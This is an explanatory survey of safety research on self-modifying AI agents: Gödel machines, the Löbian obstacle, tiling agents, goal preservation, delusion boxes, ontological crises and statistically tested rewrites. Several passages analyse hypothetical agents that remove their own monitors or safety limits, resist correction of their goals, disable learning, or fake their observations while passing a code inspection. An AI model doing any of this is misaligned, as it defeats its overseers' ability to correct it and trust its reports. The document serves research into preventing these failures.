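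If the axioms imply that no program can earn more than 2 units an hour or take less than five hours to install, the machine can finish the proof. Searching for another hour would yield at most 1 + 94 × 2 = 189, which is less than 190. If a program that earns 3 units an hour might exist, waiting could yield 283, and the machine would have to prove something about its chances of finding that program.

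Schmidhuber's main result is that every rewrite the machine makes is *globally optimal* if the axioms are consistent. Here, "globally optimal" means that making the rewrite now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one, not that the new program is the best possible. In a relaxed version, the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change won't make things worse.

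Utility covers the machine's whole future, so a proof of the target theorem also accounts for every later rewrite, including changes to the searcher. A machine that considers weakening its own gate, as the pond robot did, must therefore account for what the weaker gate will let through. But the theorem is about utility, not safety, so a machine whose utility function favours harmful fast trips may prove that it should switch to them.

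### Proofs from wrong axioms

A Gödel machine ignores any useful rewrite that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber notes that some environments and utility functions make every target theorem unprovable, and that a real machine also misses proofs that are too long for its time and memory. He argues that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers often adopt a change after testing it, without proving that it is an improvement.

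The environment axioms are a bigger problem for safety. If they set the maximum strength of wind gusts at 0.2 and stronger gusts occur, a van whose policy the machine has proved safe may still leave the road.

The machine may prove that it should remove its protection against such errors. Under the axioms, the van's monitor for unexplained movement can never raise an alarm. The monitor therefore only uses computing time, and removing it provably increases utility. The machine could then not detect the shift that invalidates its proofs.

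Designers can reduce this risk with weaker axioms. Schmidhuber lets the axioms specify a set of possible probability distributions, which could include every computable one. The monitor would then be useful in some of these environments, so the machine could no longer prove that the monitor is useless. But allowing for more conditions would also make other proofs harder, as it does in worst-case verification.

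### Why a shared theory causes trouble

An agent that builds a much more capable successor usually can't predict each of the successor's decisions, because if it could, it would already be as capable. *New report* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the *Vingean principle*. The report introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on what they call *Vingean reflection*, in which an agent reasons about such a successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares don't expect real agents to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but they consider proof the best available model of this kind of abstract reasoning.

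Requiring a safety proof with every modification leaves open how an agent can approve a successor that has the same requirement. This problem comes up in *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, an online discussion in which one participant suggests the requirement and accepts that it would exclude some changes that are safe but unprovable. The reply is that MIRI's work starts from exactly this strategy and that the difficulty is approving the successor, not losing those changes.

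Suppose a program guards a pantry. Each day, somebody offers it either food or a replacement program. The guard must accept chocolate and refuse all other food. If it accepts a replacement, the replacement takes over the next day. Call a program *strict* if neither it nor any of its successors will ever accept food other than chocolate. The guard accepts a replacement only if it finds a proof in the theory T that the replacement is strict.

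Somebody now offers a replacement, B, which works in the same way but searches for proofs twice as fast. The guard tries to prove that B is strict:

1. B's code shows that B accepts no food other than chocolate.
2. B accepts a replacement q only if T proves that q is strict.
3. Therefore any replacement that B accepts is strict.

Step 3 relies on the principle that if T proves that q is strict, then q is strict. The guard needs a proof of this principle, for every q, within T itself. *Löb's theorem* rules this out. It states that T proves "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's:

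1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Add "not P" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T doesn't prove P.
3. If T doesn't prove P, adding "not P" can't create a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this. So "not P" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

Let q be a program that accepts liquorice whenever anyone offers it. T can easily prove that q isn't strict. If T also proved "if T proves that q is strict, then q is strict", then by Löb's theorem T would prove that q is strict, and T would be inconsistent. So the guard can't prove that B would refuse q. If T proves only true statements, B would in fact always refuse it.

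This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The guard can't approve any B that relies on proofs in T, even if B is less capable, more cautious, or an exact copy of the guard.

Real programs stop searching for proofs after some time, which in principle avoids the problem. If B considers only proofs of up to a million symbols, T can prove that none of them shows the liquorice program to be strict, because the guard can check them all. But the guard would then be working out B's decisions in advance, and according to the Vingean principle, an agent usually can't do that for a more capable successor.

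Löb's theorem can sometimes help an agent trust its successors. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* explores this with a sequence of agents that share a theory T. Each agent can quit, continue the sequence or cause an explosion, and looks for proofs about these options in a fixed order. If T proves "if T proves that the next agent will continue, then it will continue", then by Löb's theorem T proves that the next agent will continue.

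The shortcut works for some search orders. But if an agent has to consider an explosion before it reaches a correct statement about continuing, its predecessor can't trust it. This is because an inconsistent theory would prove whichever statement came first, and the agents can't prove that their theory is consistent. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* concludes that the shortcut isn't a robust basis for trusting successors, since a harmless-looking change in the search order can break it.

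*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem disappears once we recognise that an agent can hold beliefs outside its logic. An agent that acts on proofs in a theory already assumes that the theory proves only true statements. It can apply the same assumption to other agents' proofs, so a proof from any source is enough reason to believe its conclusion.

This explains why the guard can act on a finished proof it is given. But B will rely on proofs that don't exist yet, so the guard needs the assumption as a step in its argument that B is strict. If the guard adds the assumption to its rules for approving successors, it is reasoning in a stronger theory than T. It can then approve successors that rely on T, but not ones that rely on the stronger theory.

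### Successors with weaker theories

In their 2013 paper on *tiling agents*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider adding such an assumption at every level as one solution. Tiling agents approve successors similar to themselves, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* summarises the paper in less technical language.

Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. A guard that uses T₃ can prove that a replacement using T₂ is strict, because T₃ includes the principle that whatever T₂ proves is true. That replacement can accept one that uses T₁, which can accept one that uses T₀.

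The last guard can still approve some simple programs, such as one that accepts chocolate and never accepts a replacement, but not another guard that relies on proofs in T₀. So the number of such rewrites is limited from the start, and each successor has a weaker theory than the one before, even if it is faster and more capable in other ways. Starting at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ allows a million rewrites, but an agent that rewrote itself every second would use them up in less than 12 days.

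### A theory with an unspecified number

*Parametric polymorphism*, another approach in the paper, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. The theory, T_κ, consists of arithmetic with an extra symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and the following principle for every statement φ:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

An agent that finds a proof about κ can therefore rely only on the slightly weaker statement about κ − 1. This avoids the contradiction because T_κ can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would also prove its own consistency.

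The principle holds for every value of κ. It holds trivially when κ is 0. If it holds when κ is 5, then everything T_κ proves is true when κ is 5. So if T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(5) is true, which is what the principle requires when κ is 6. The same argument leads from 6 to 7, and so on.

Suppose the pantry guard now accepts a replacement only if T_κ proves that the pantry will stay free of other food for κ days after the replacement takes over. Somebody offers B, which uses the same rule. The guard can prove that B passes:

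1. If κ is 0, there are no days to consider.
2. If κ is greater than 0, B's code shows that B itself accepts only chocolate.
3. If B accepts a replacement q, then T_κ proves that q keeps the pantry safe for κ days. By the principle, q really does so for κ − 1 days.
4. B was in charge for at least one day, so at most κ − 1 of the κ days remain, and q's guarantee covers them.

B can approve its own successor by the same argument, and the theory never gets weaker. A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains this to someone who thought that the chain must be finite. The agents never learn anything about the size of κ, and they can always approve successors of the same design.

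They give up the ability to prove within T_κ that the pantry will stay safe forever. An outside observer who accepts the argument about 5, 6 and 7 can still conclude that it will, because κ could be any number. The method also works only for goals that still hold when κ is reduced to κ − 1. "Nothing bad happens for κ days" is one such goal, because safety for κ days includes safety for κ − 1 days, but many other goals don't have this form.

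An agent that pursues such goals isn't necessarily good at achieving them. The same comment describes *satisficers*, which accept any plan that is good enough, as the first agents that could provably approve others like themselves. *Meliorisers*, which accept any plan better than a fallback, came next. Neither type looks for the best available plan. Research on agents that maximise expected utility approaches self-trust differently.

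Too much self-trust can also be harmful. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, on any day it likes, and may wait whenever it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed. If it could trust all its successors completely, it would prove that waiting was fine. Its successor would do the same the next day, and nobody would ever press the button. Yudkowsky calls this the *procrastination paradox*. A solution must therefore let an agent trust its successors enough to rewrite itself, but not so much that each can leave pressing the button to the next.

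### Self-trust in a theorem prover

In a 2015 paper, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tested whether these ideas work in HOL4, theorem-proving software based on higher-order logic. They implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". To get around Löb's theorem, they assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms can't prove it exists.

With this assumption, they could build a mathematical model of HOL within HOL in which everything HOL proves is true. They then showed how to ensure that a statement means the same thing inside and outside the model, so that a provable statement is also true outside it. Assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, they extended the principle to a version of parametric polymorphism for systems that replace themselves.

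The work shows that a computer can carry out the reasoning and produce proofs that software can check. But the extra assumptions serve the same purpose as the principles that separate T₁ from T₀, so anyone who doubts those assumptions has no reason to trust the result. A theorem prover that can reason about its own logic is also still far from an agent that acts in the world and has to prove that a large program is safe.

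### Keeping the logic fixed

The obstacle may matter less if someone outside the agent trusts the theory T. The pantry's owner can reason that T proves only true statements, so any replacement that T proves strict really is strict. The guard can't complete this argument within T, but it doesn't need to, because the owner has already decided to rely on T.

A comment on the *Walkthrough* suggests a rule that would use this. An agent may act only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it may build only successors that follow the same two restrictions. The guard then has to prove that B's code contains these restrictions, but not that everything T proves is true.

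The agent can still make many improvements. To install a faster proof checker, for example, it only has to prove that any proof the new checker accepts is also valid in T. This is a fact about two programs, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the agent from proving it. The same rule would stop the pond robot from replacing its gate with one that checks only its usual route, because the new gate would accept policies that the old one rejects.

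The comment acknowledges that the agents can never improve their basic logic. People would have to approve any stronger theory, and the checker would need protection from edits that bypass the rule.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, expects the Löbian obstacle to matter for agents that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter suggests that researchers might make faster progress by fixing the top level of the learning algorithm while still letting the rest of the agent become very powerful. This seems reasonable for near-term systems, because a theory such as ordinary set theory already covers most of the mathematics that engineers use. A proof about the top level wouldn't show whether an agent could work around it, though.

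### What no proof can supply

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who writes about AI ethics, objects that proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities. For the van, these assumptions are much more doubtful than arithmetic. Suppose the axioms imply that a gust above 0.2 occurs on at most one trip in 1,000, and the agent proves that its successor leaves the lane only in such a gust. The successor is then safe on at least 99.9% of trips. If the climate changes and such gusts occur on 5% of trips, the guarantee falls to 95%, even if the agent has overcome the Löbian obstacle.

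A defender of proofs could reply that a false assumption about the wind affects only conclusions about the wind, while an inconsistent theory can prove anything, including that every rewrite is safe. Proofs also help separate the two kinds of error. If the van leaves its lane in a gust of 0.1, the error is in the proof, the checker or the model of the van, not in the assumption about strong gusts.

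The agent can also leave some probabilities unspecified and prove that its successor will handle them. If the axioms specify only that strong gusts occur on 0% to 10% of trips, a proof could cover a successor that estimates the rate from its own recordings and slows down when the rate is high. The guarantee would then hold if the rate rose from 0.1% to 5%, but not if it rose to 20%, and someone still has to choose the 10% limit. Statistical Gödel machines accept rewrites based on samples, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tests the rewritten agent instead of relying on proofs.

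## Would an agent that can rewrite its goals and rules keep them?

An agent that can rewrite its goals will keep them if it predicts what each rewrite would do, judges the result by its current goals and always picks the best option. Real agents don't always pick the best option, and small errors in their choices can grow until none of the original behaviour is left. The agent also has no such reason to keep a safety rule that isn't part of its goals.

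An agent chooses among the rewrites its gate allows according to its goals, so it may be able to delete a safety rule but have no reason to. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turn this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and find where it fails. At every step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Neither its utility nor its beliefs depend on the rewrites themselves, so it gets no penalty for rewriting.

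They define three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts it as if its policy would not change. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what it would do under its modified policy.

Suppose a delivery van's utility is 1 for a trip that hurts nobody and 0 for any other trip. In the evening it can replace this with a utility function that is always 1. In the morning it chooses between a careful route, which is safe on 98% of trips, and a fast route, which is safe on 70%. If it made the replacement, it has no reason to prefer either route, so suppose it picks one at random. Then 84% of its trips are safe.

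| Kind of agent | Policy it assumes for the morning | Utility function it uses to judge the morning | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Old or new | New | 0.98 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Old | Old | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Realistic | New | Old | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The hedonistic van replaces its goal, whichever policy it assumes, because the new function gives every outcome the top score. The ignorant van is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. Only the realistic van has a reason to keep its goal.

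Designers can easily build in ignorance of self-modification, because many of them model actions as affecting only the world, not the agent. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. In their model, this is also a self-modification because it changes how the rover will act.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy acts as well as the first one would have, as judged by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would do worse after some possible observation and no better after any other. Installing that successor has a lower expected utility than keeping the first policy, so an optimal agent doesn't do it. Any successor it does install is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to the next rewrite. The agent can still make harmless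 changes, such as speeding up its code.

The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds that it holds with probability 1, not in every conceivable case. This distinction matters for an agent that has ruled something out, though not in the original model, where every possible observation has positive probability. For example, a van that is certain no gust will exceed 0.2 expects to lose nothing by installing a successor that fails in stronger gusts.

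### What goal preservation leaves out

Suppose the van's utility is the number of parcels it delivers, and a separate program limits its speed. The van delivers eight parcels a day with the limit and would deliver ten without it. A realistic van would delete the limit, because it correctly predicts the result and judges that result by its current goal. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the initial policy is optimal, because the speed limit makes the van's initial policy suboptimal.

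For goal preservation to protect the speed limit, the owner has to include the limit in the van's utility function. If a day of speeding reduced the van's utility by three parcels' worth, deleting the limit would lower its total utility from eight to seven, so the van would keep the limit.

A realistic agent preserves a bad goal just as reliably as a good one. If the owner finds that the utility function ignores injuries to cyclists and tries to correct it, the van may predict that it will then make nine deliveries a day instead of ten. That is a loss under its current goal, so the van has a reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem with realistic agents. *Corrigibility*, the willingness to accept such corrections, doesn't follow from goal preservation and may conflict with it.

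Two of their other problems concern learning. Designers might want an agent to refine its utility function as it learns what people want. But if a realistic agent judges the future by its first utility function, it has a reason to turn that learning off. It may also turn off exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that seem inferior in case they turn out to be better. Exploring usually lowers the agent's expected utility, so it has a reason to stop.

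A realistic agent could still learn. Ordinary learning isn't self-modification in this model, because the rule that turns experience into actions stays the same. The agent has a reason to remove only the kinds of learning that work against its present utility.

### Changing the evidence instead of the goal

An agent can also keep its goal but alter the evidence that the goal has been met. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1. A realistic agent would not change its utility function, because a successor with constant utility would play worse. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report a win, if its utility depends only on what the program reports.

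Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study this question using a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They consider four agents, which respectively seek reward, a goal described in terms of observations, correct predictions, and new knowledge. They argue that the first three will use the box. The prediction-seeker, for instance, sets it to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeker avoids using the box constantly because observations it writes itself teach it nothing about the world.

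Suppose the reward-seeker's rewards lie between 0 and 1, it believes with probability P that its world contains such a box, and it expects an average reward of r if it leaves the box alone. Its expected reward from using the box is at least P. Its expected reward from not using it is at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.9, it uses the box by the time it is 91% sure the box exists.

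Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always earns zero, and the agent still learns the true reward while using the box. Once the box is set to the highest reward, the agent can lose reward only if the environment replaces its code. Its best strategy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive unchanged. An inspector who checked the agent's code for changes would find none, although the agent no longer did its intended work.

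A Gödel machine's proof requirement wouldn't prevent this, as they note. If the machine's utility is the reward it receives, using the box may provably increase that utility.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to give up its code. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes offering an agent a very large reward for making itself unable to act. Suppose the van would otherwise earn 50 over its remaining life, and the offer is worth 100. The van should accept if it is more than 50% sure that the offer is genuine. If it accepts and the offer is fake, it gets almost nothing, and anything that depended on it stops as well.

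### How small errors of choice grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes an agent that always finds the best option. Tětek and colleagues examine imperfectly rational agents, which may choose slightly worse options than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs, or discount the future too heavily. Only the first kind of error, choosing slightly worse options, can grow through self-modification.

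Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 unit of utility a day, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. The most it can expect from any day onwards is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The table shows the largest possible loss, as seen from the day in question:

| Imperfection | Loss on day 1 | Loss on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice costs up to 0.1 in total expected utility | 0.1 | 10 |
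| Utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 each day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predictions are wrong by up to 0.01 in total variation each day | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The loss in the first row grows because the agent can postpone a failure until discounting makes it negligible. Suppose the agent installs a chain of policies that work perfectly for 44 days and earn nothing afterwards. On day 1, the lost earnings from day 45 onwards are worth 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the agent's choice is still within 0.1 of the best one. But by day 45, the agent has lost everything it could have earned from then on.

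In general, if the first choice costs at most ε and the discount factor is γ, the expected loss at step t is at most

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) ).

Tětek and colleagues prove that the worst case comes within a factor of γ of this bound. Greater accuracy delays the failure, but not by much. An agent whose first choice loses at most 0.001 instead of 0.1 is a hundred times more accurate, but it can still install a chain that fails after 88 days, which is only twice as long. Greater patience delays the failure more. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 1% of the maximum, the chain has to work for 459 days.

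An agent can also make a large mistake about a rare event. If an observation has a 1% chance of appearing, a successor that earns nothing after it reduces expected reward by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. This loss is also within the agent's margin of error, and serious accidents are often rare.

Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still makes the best choice according to that function, so its successors do too, and the mistake stays the same size. This holds only if the error is small in every situation. Goal misgeneralisation doesn't meet this condition, because the learned goal can match the intended one in training and differ completely elsewhere.

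The result describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decline like this. Their comparison also assumes that agents that can't rewrite themselves stay within the error limit at every step. If the limit applied only to the first step, a fixed policy could also work for 44 days and then fail. Self-modification adds the risk that later decisions will come from policies far less accurate than the first.

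By its own standard, the agent never loses more than ε, because it gives day 45 so little weight. But designers often use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. The people who live with the agent on day 45 care about that day as much as any other.

The theorem also gives the owner a reason to keep a copy of the original policy where the agent can't alter it. If that policy would still choose actions within ε of the best in the agent's present situation, restoring it loses at most ε and may recover a great deal.

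### Trusting a successor's judgement

The Löbian obstacle makes it hard for agents that rely on proof to approve successors that do the same. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this by studying agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an agent *trusts* its later self if it wouldn't choose to make any of a particular set of possible modifications to that self.

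An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present situation. Suppose somebody who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he pays it $100 if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that is willing to pay gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. If it could, it would rewrite itself before the flip so that it would pay. An updateless agent already pays, so in this case it has no reason to rewrite itself.

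The simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on how the agent behaves, any policy that includes a rewrite has an equivalent policy without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But because this agent makes all its decisions at once, it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

A more realistic agent decides separately what to do in each situation, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes there is a 70% chance that its other choice is red, the expected value of red is $3.50 and that of green is $3. It would gain from a rewrite that forces the other choice to be green.

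The main theorem of Demski and colleagues has five assumptions, which rule out such cases:

1. Each rewrite changes the agent's response to one other situation and can't trigger further rewrites.
2. Forcing a later choice is worth the same as only pretending to force it when the agent would have made that choice anyway.
3. The agent expects at least as much from leaving the later choice to its usual rule as from the best specific combination of present and later choices.
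4. It is certain that the later choice that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination.
5. It is certain that its later choices will follow its usual rule, though it needn't know what they will be.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Forcing a later choice is worth no more than the best combination of choices, by the second assumption, and the agent can expect at least that much without forcing anything, by the last three.

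The result depends most on the third assumption. Suppose the van now estimates that route A will be worth 8 tomorrow and route B 7. If it expects only 7.5 from tomorrow's choice, because it may calculate badly, it will force itself to take A. The assumption rules this out by requiring it to expect at least 8. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge that the limits on rewrites are severe.

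*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the third assumption by allowing a shortfall. If the van expects 7.5 instead of 8, the shortfall is 0.5, and any advantage it sees in rewriting itself is at most 0.5. Errors in the fourth and fifth assumptions add to this limit but don't multiply it. The paper then proves that the average advantage per round shrinks to zero as the agent learns, provided its estimates keep up with the rewards it receives and its choices meet certain conditions.

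One of these conditions is that the agent's behavior in one situation carries no information about its behavior in another. To drop this condition, the paper proposes either letting the agent settle for a policy that may not be the best overall or requiring it to explore. For a van, exploring might mean trying routes that hurt people.

An average that shrinks to zero is also weak protection against a change that can't be undone. If the van saw a large advantage in rewriting itself only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would rewrite itself seven times in the first million rounds and the average would still approach zero, but one of those rewrites could permanently remove a safety rule.

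The probabilities in Demski and colleagues' theorem are all the agent's own beliefs. An agent that overestimates how good its successor's choices will be also satisfies the third assumption, so its trust isn't evidence that the successor is trustworthy. Demski and colleagues hope that similar theorems will cover an AI system that trusts humans enough not to interfere when someone shuts it down. The current theorems cover only an agent's trust in itself, and an agent could trust itself while pursuing a harmful goal.

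### When a rule outlives its meaning

An agent can keep a rule word for word and still lose the protection the rule gave if its model of the world changes. Suppose the pond robot's rule is never to enter a cell of type "hole". The robot then replaces its map with a better one that records the thickness of the ice at every point and has no cell types. The term "hole" in the rule no longer refers to anything on the map, so a program that checks for cells of that type finds none and approves every move.

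de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*. An *ontology* here is the set of things and states that an agent's model contains. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, it is no longer clear how to evaluate its goal.

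Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of raw observations, which stay the same when the model changes. The utility functions in Everitt and colleagues' theorem have this form, since they depend only on the agent's actions and observations. But an agent with such a goal may have a reason to manipulate its observations, as the delusion box shows. de Blanc rejects this solution because people care about what happens in the world, not about the agent's inputs.

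He instead proposes translating the goal. Suppose an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. A program looks for a way to match each new cell with the old ones, and the old cells with the new, so that each model predicts the results of the other's moves and sensor readings as closely as possible. The best match from ten runs was:

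| New cell | Matching old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (50%) or 3 (50%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the old corridor matches the right-hand end of the new one, so the agent goes where its designers would expect. But suppose the designers had forbidden the third cell because a trapdoor lies three steps from the left-hand wall. The translated rule would fully forbid the fourth cell and only half forbid the third, where the trapdoor is. The method matches the structure of the two models, which doesn't include the designers' reason for the rule.

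de Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for a broader problem, in which the features that define a concept stop occurring together when an agent moves to a new model or new conditions. On the old pond, a hole was dark, open and unable to bear weight. After a light frost, a hole may be white and closed but still unable to bear weight. A rule based on any one of these features would have identified holes on the old pond, but only a rule about weight still works after the frost.

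Old examples may not show which translation is right. If every cell on the old map was either open water or ice 20 cm thick, the robot could translate "hole" as ice thinner than 1 cm or as ice thinner than 15 cm. Both translations fit every old label, but a patch 4 cm thick counts as a hole only under the second.

The owner can make the gate reject any new world model until someone has translated each safety rule into the new model's terms and checked the translation. While the meaning of "hole" is in doubt, the robot can avoid everything that any plausible translation forbids, which here means all ice thinner than 15 cm. This is safe if one of the translations is right, but it may leave the robot no route to the goal.

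## Can statistical tests keep an endless series of rewrites safe?

Statistical tests can limit the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that doesn't improve a measured score, even over an endless series of rewrites. But a rewrite can raise the score while making the agent more dangerous.

Suppose a delivery van tests each proposed rewrite on a sample of trips and accepts it if the result would be unlikely for a rewrite that doesn't help. With the usual error rate of 5%, a useless rewrite passes one time in twenty. After 100 useless rewrites, the chance that at least one has passed is 99.4%, and in an endless series the van is certain to accept one eventually.

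An error budget prevents this. Equal shares, like those for the 20 updates of a safety margin, work only if the owner knows the number of tests in advance. For an endless series, the shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within the budget. For example, test number k could get

α_k = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

Test k is allowed a 0.05/(k(k + 1)) chance of a mistake, so the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k shares add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(k + 1)), which never reaches 5%. The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it also stays within 5%. This holds even if each rewrite depends on the results of earlier tests.

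### Replacing the proof with a test

The original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace that proof with a statistical test. In the current version of their design, each rewrite goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes some rewrites and may compare them on development data.
2. It chooses one and freezes it, along with the current version, the score and the test.
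3. It sets aside this test's share of the error budget before seeing any results. It doesn't get the share back if the rewrite fails.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh examples and installs the rewrite only if the test passes.

The examples in step 4 have to be fresh because the rewrite that did best in step 1 may simply have been lucky.

Each comparison gives a difference X between −1 and 1, which is positive when the rewrite does better. One of the tests works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1 and multiplying it by 1 + 0.2X after each comparison. If the rewrite is no better than the current version, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At an error rate of 5%, the stake has to reach 20, which takes at least 17 comparisons. With the shares above, the tenth test's stake has to reach 2,200,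 which takes at least 43 comparisons.

A test of this kind is *anytime-valid*, meaning the agent can check the stake after every comparison and stop as soon as it is high enough. Using an ordinary test with a fixed sample size this way raises its error rate, because every extra look is another chance for a lucky result.

The main theorem assumes that test k has probability at most α_k of accepting a rewrite that brings no improvement, whatever happened before. If the α_k add up to at most δ, the chance of ever accepting such a rewrite is at most δ. If the score and the evaluation conditions also stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted rewrite raises the agent's expected score, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept any.

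The agent must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data, the test itself or the record of how much of the budget it has used. A rewrite of the gate, such as the pond robot's proposal to check only the cells on its usual route, therefore needs a separate argument.

Wu and colleagues credit earlier work on the statistics by Feng, Emerson and Simon, who in 2021 studied how to approve a long series of updates to medical software. The paper by Wu and colleagues lists no journal or conference, so it counts as a preprint.

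### What the error budget costs

Wu and colleagues compared an error budget with simpler rules on two artificial tasks. In one, an agent adjusted a program that approximates integrals, and the score was the percentage of 36 problems solved accurately enough. In the other, the researchers generated rewrites with known effects, and the score was the sum of the accepted rewrites' effects. Each run had 40 rounds, and the table gives averages over 2,000 runs.

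| Task and rule | Runs with a mistaken acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals, brief screening only | 76.5% | 75.8 | 320 |
| Integrals, 5% error rate for each test | 0% | 77.7 | 2,634 |
| Integrals, shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7 | 2,848 |
| Small known effects, 5% error rate for each test | 3.95% | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| Small known effects, shared 5% budget | 0.15% | 0.031 | 6,737 |

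On the integrals, careful testing was clearly better than brief screening, but sharing the budget did not help further. On the second task, the shared budget prevented most mistakes but also about three-quarters of the progress. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were harmless because the rewrites had no effect. With a 5% error rate for each test, only one run in 2,000 accepted a rewrite that made things worse.

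They also ran the full procedure on an image classifier, but only for two rewrites. The first reduced the learning rate. In 25,000 paired comparisons, the new version alone was right 3,941 times and the old version alone 954 times, so the agent installed the rewrite. The second rewrite, trained from the new version, had scored 0.43 percentage points higher on the development data. On fresh draws, it alone was right 401 times and the version it would have replaced 405 times, so the agent rejected it.

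This shows the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to check its error rate. The paper also reports a 40-round run from earlier work but treats it as exploratory. On two other tasks, the researchers had reported acceptances that the published bounds didn't support, and they no longer count those as certified.

### An agent that produces its own test data

The theorem requires a valid source of fresh examples, but an agent's rewrites can change the examples it encounters. Sengupta (2026) designs an agent for this situation in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*. The agent's language model never changes, but the agent can change how often it uses each of a fixed set of short strategy instructions. It can also edit the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and other software around the model.

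Separate control programs use anytime-valid tests to decide which changes take effect. After each round, they record the decision and how much of a fixed error budget it used, so an auditor can check the whole series later. Keeping the model frozen makes it easier to measure how far each change moves the agent, but it also means the tests can only select among things the model can already do.

Sengupta combines published guarantees and proves no new ones. Most of these guarantees assume that the data come from outside the agent. A known exception is that repeated retraining stabilizes if each policy change shifts the data only slightly, a condition much like the contraction condition for recalculated safety margins. Sengupta calls it an "open conjecture" whether the other guarantees hold when the agent influences its own data.

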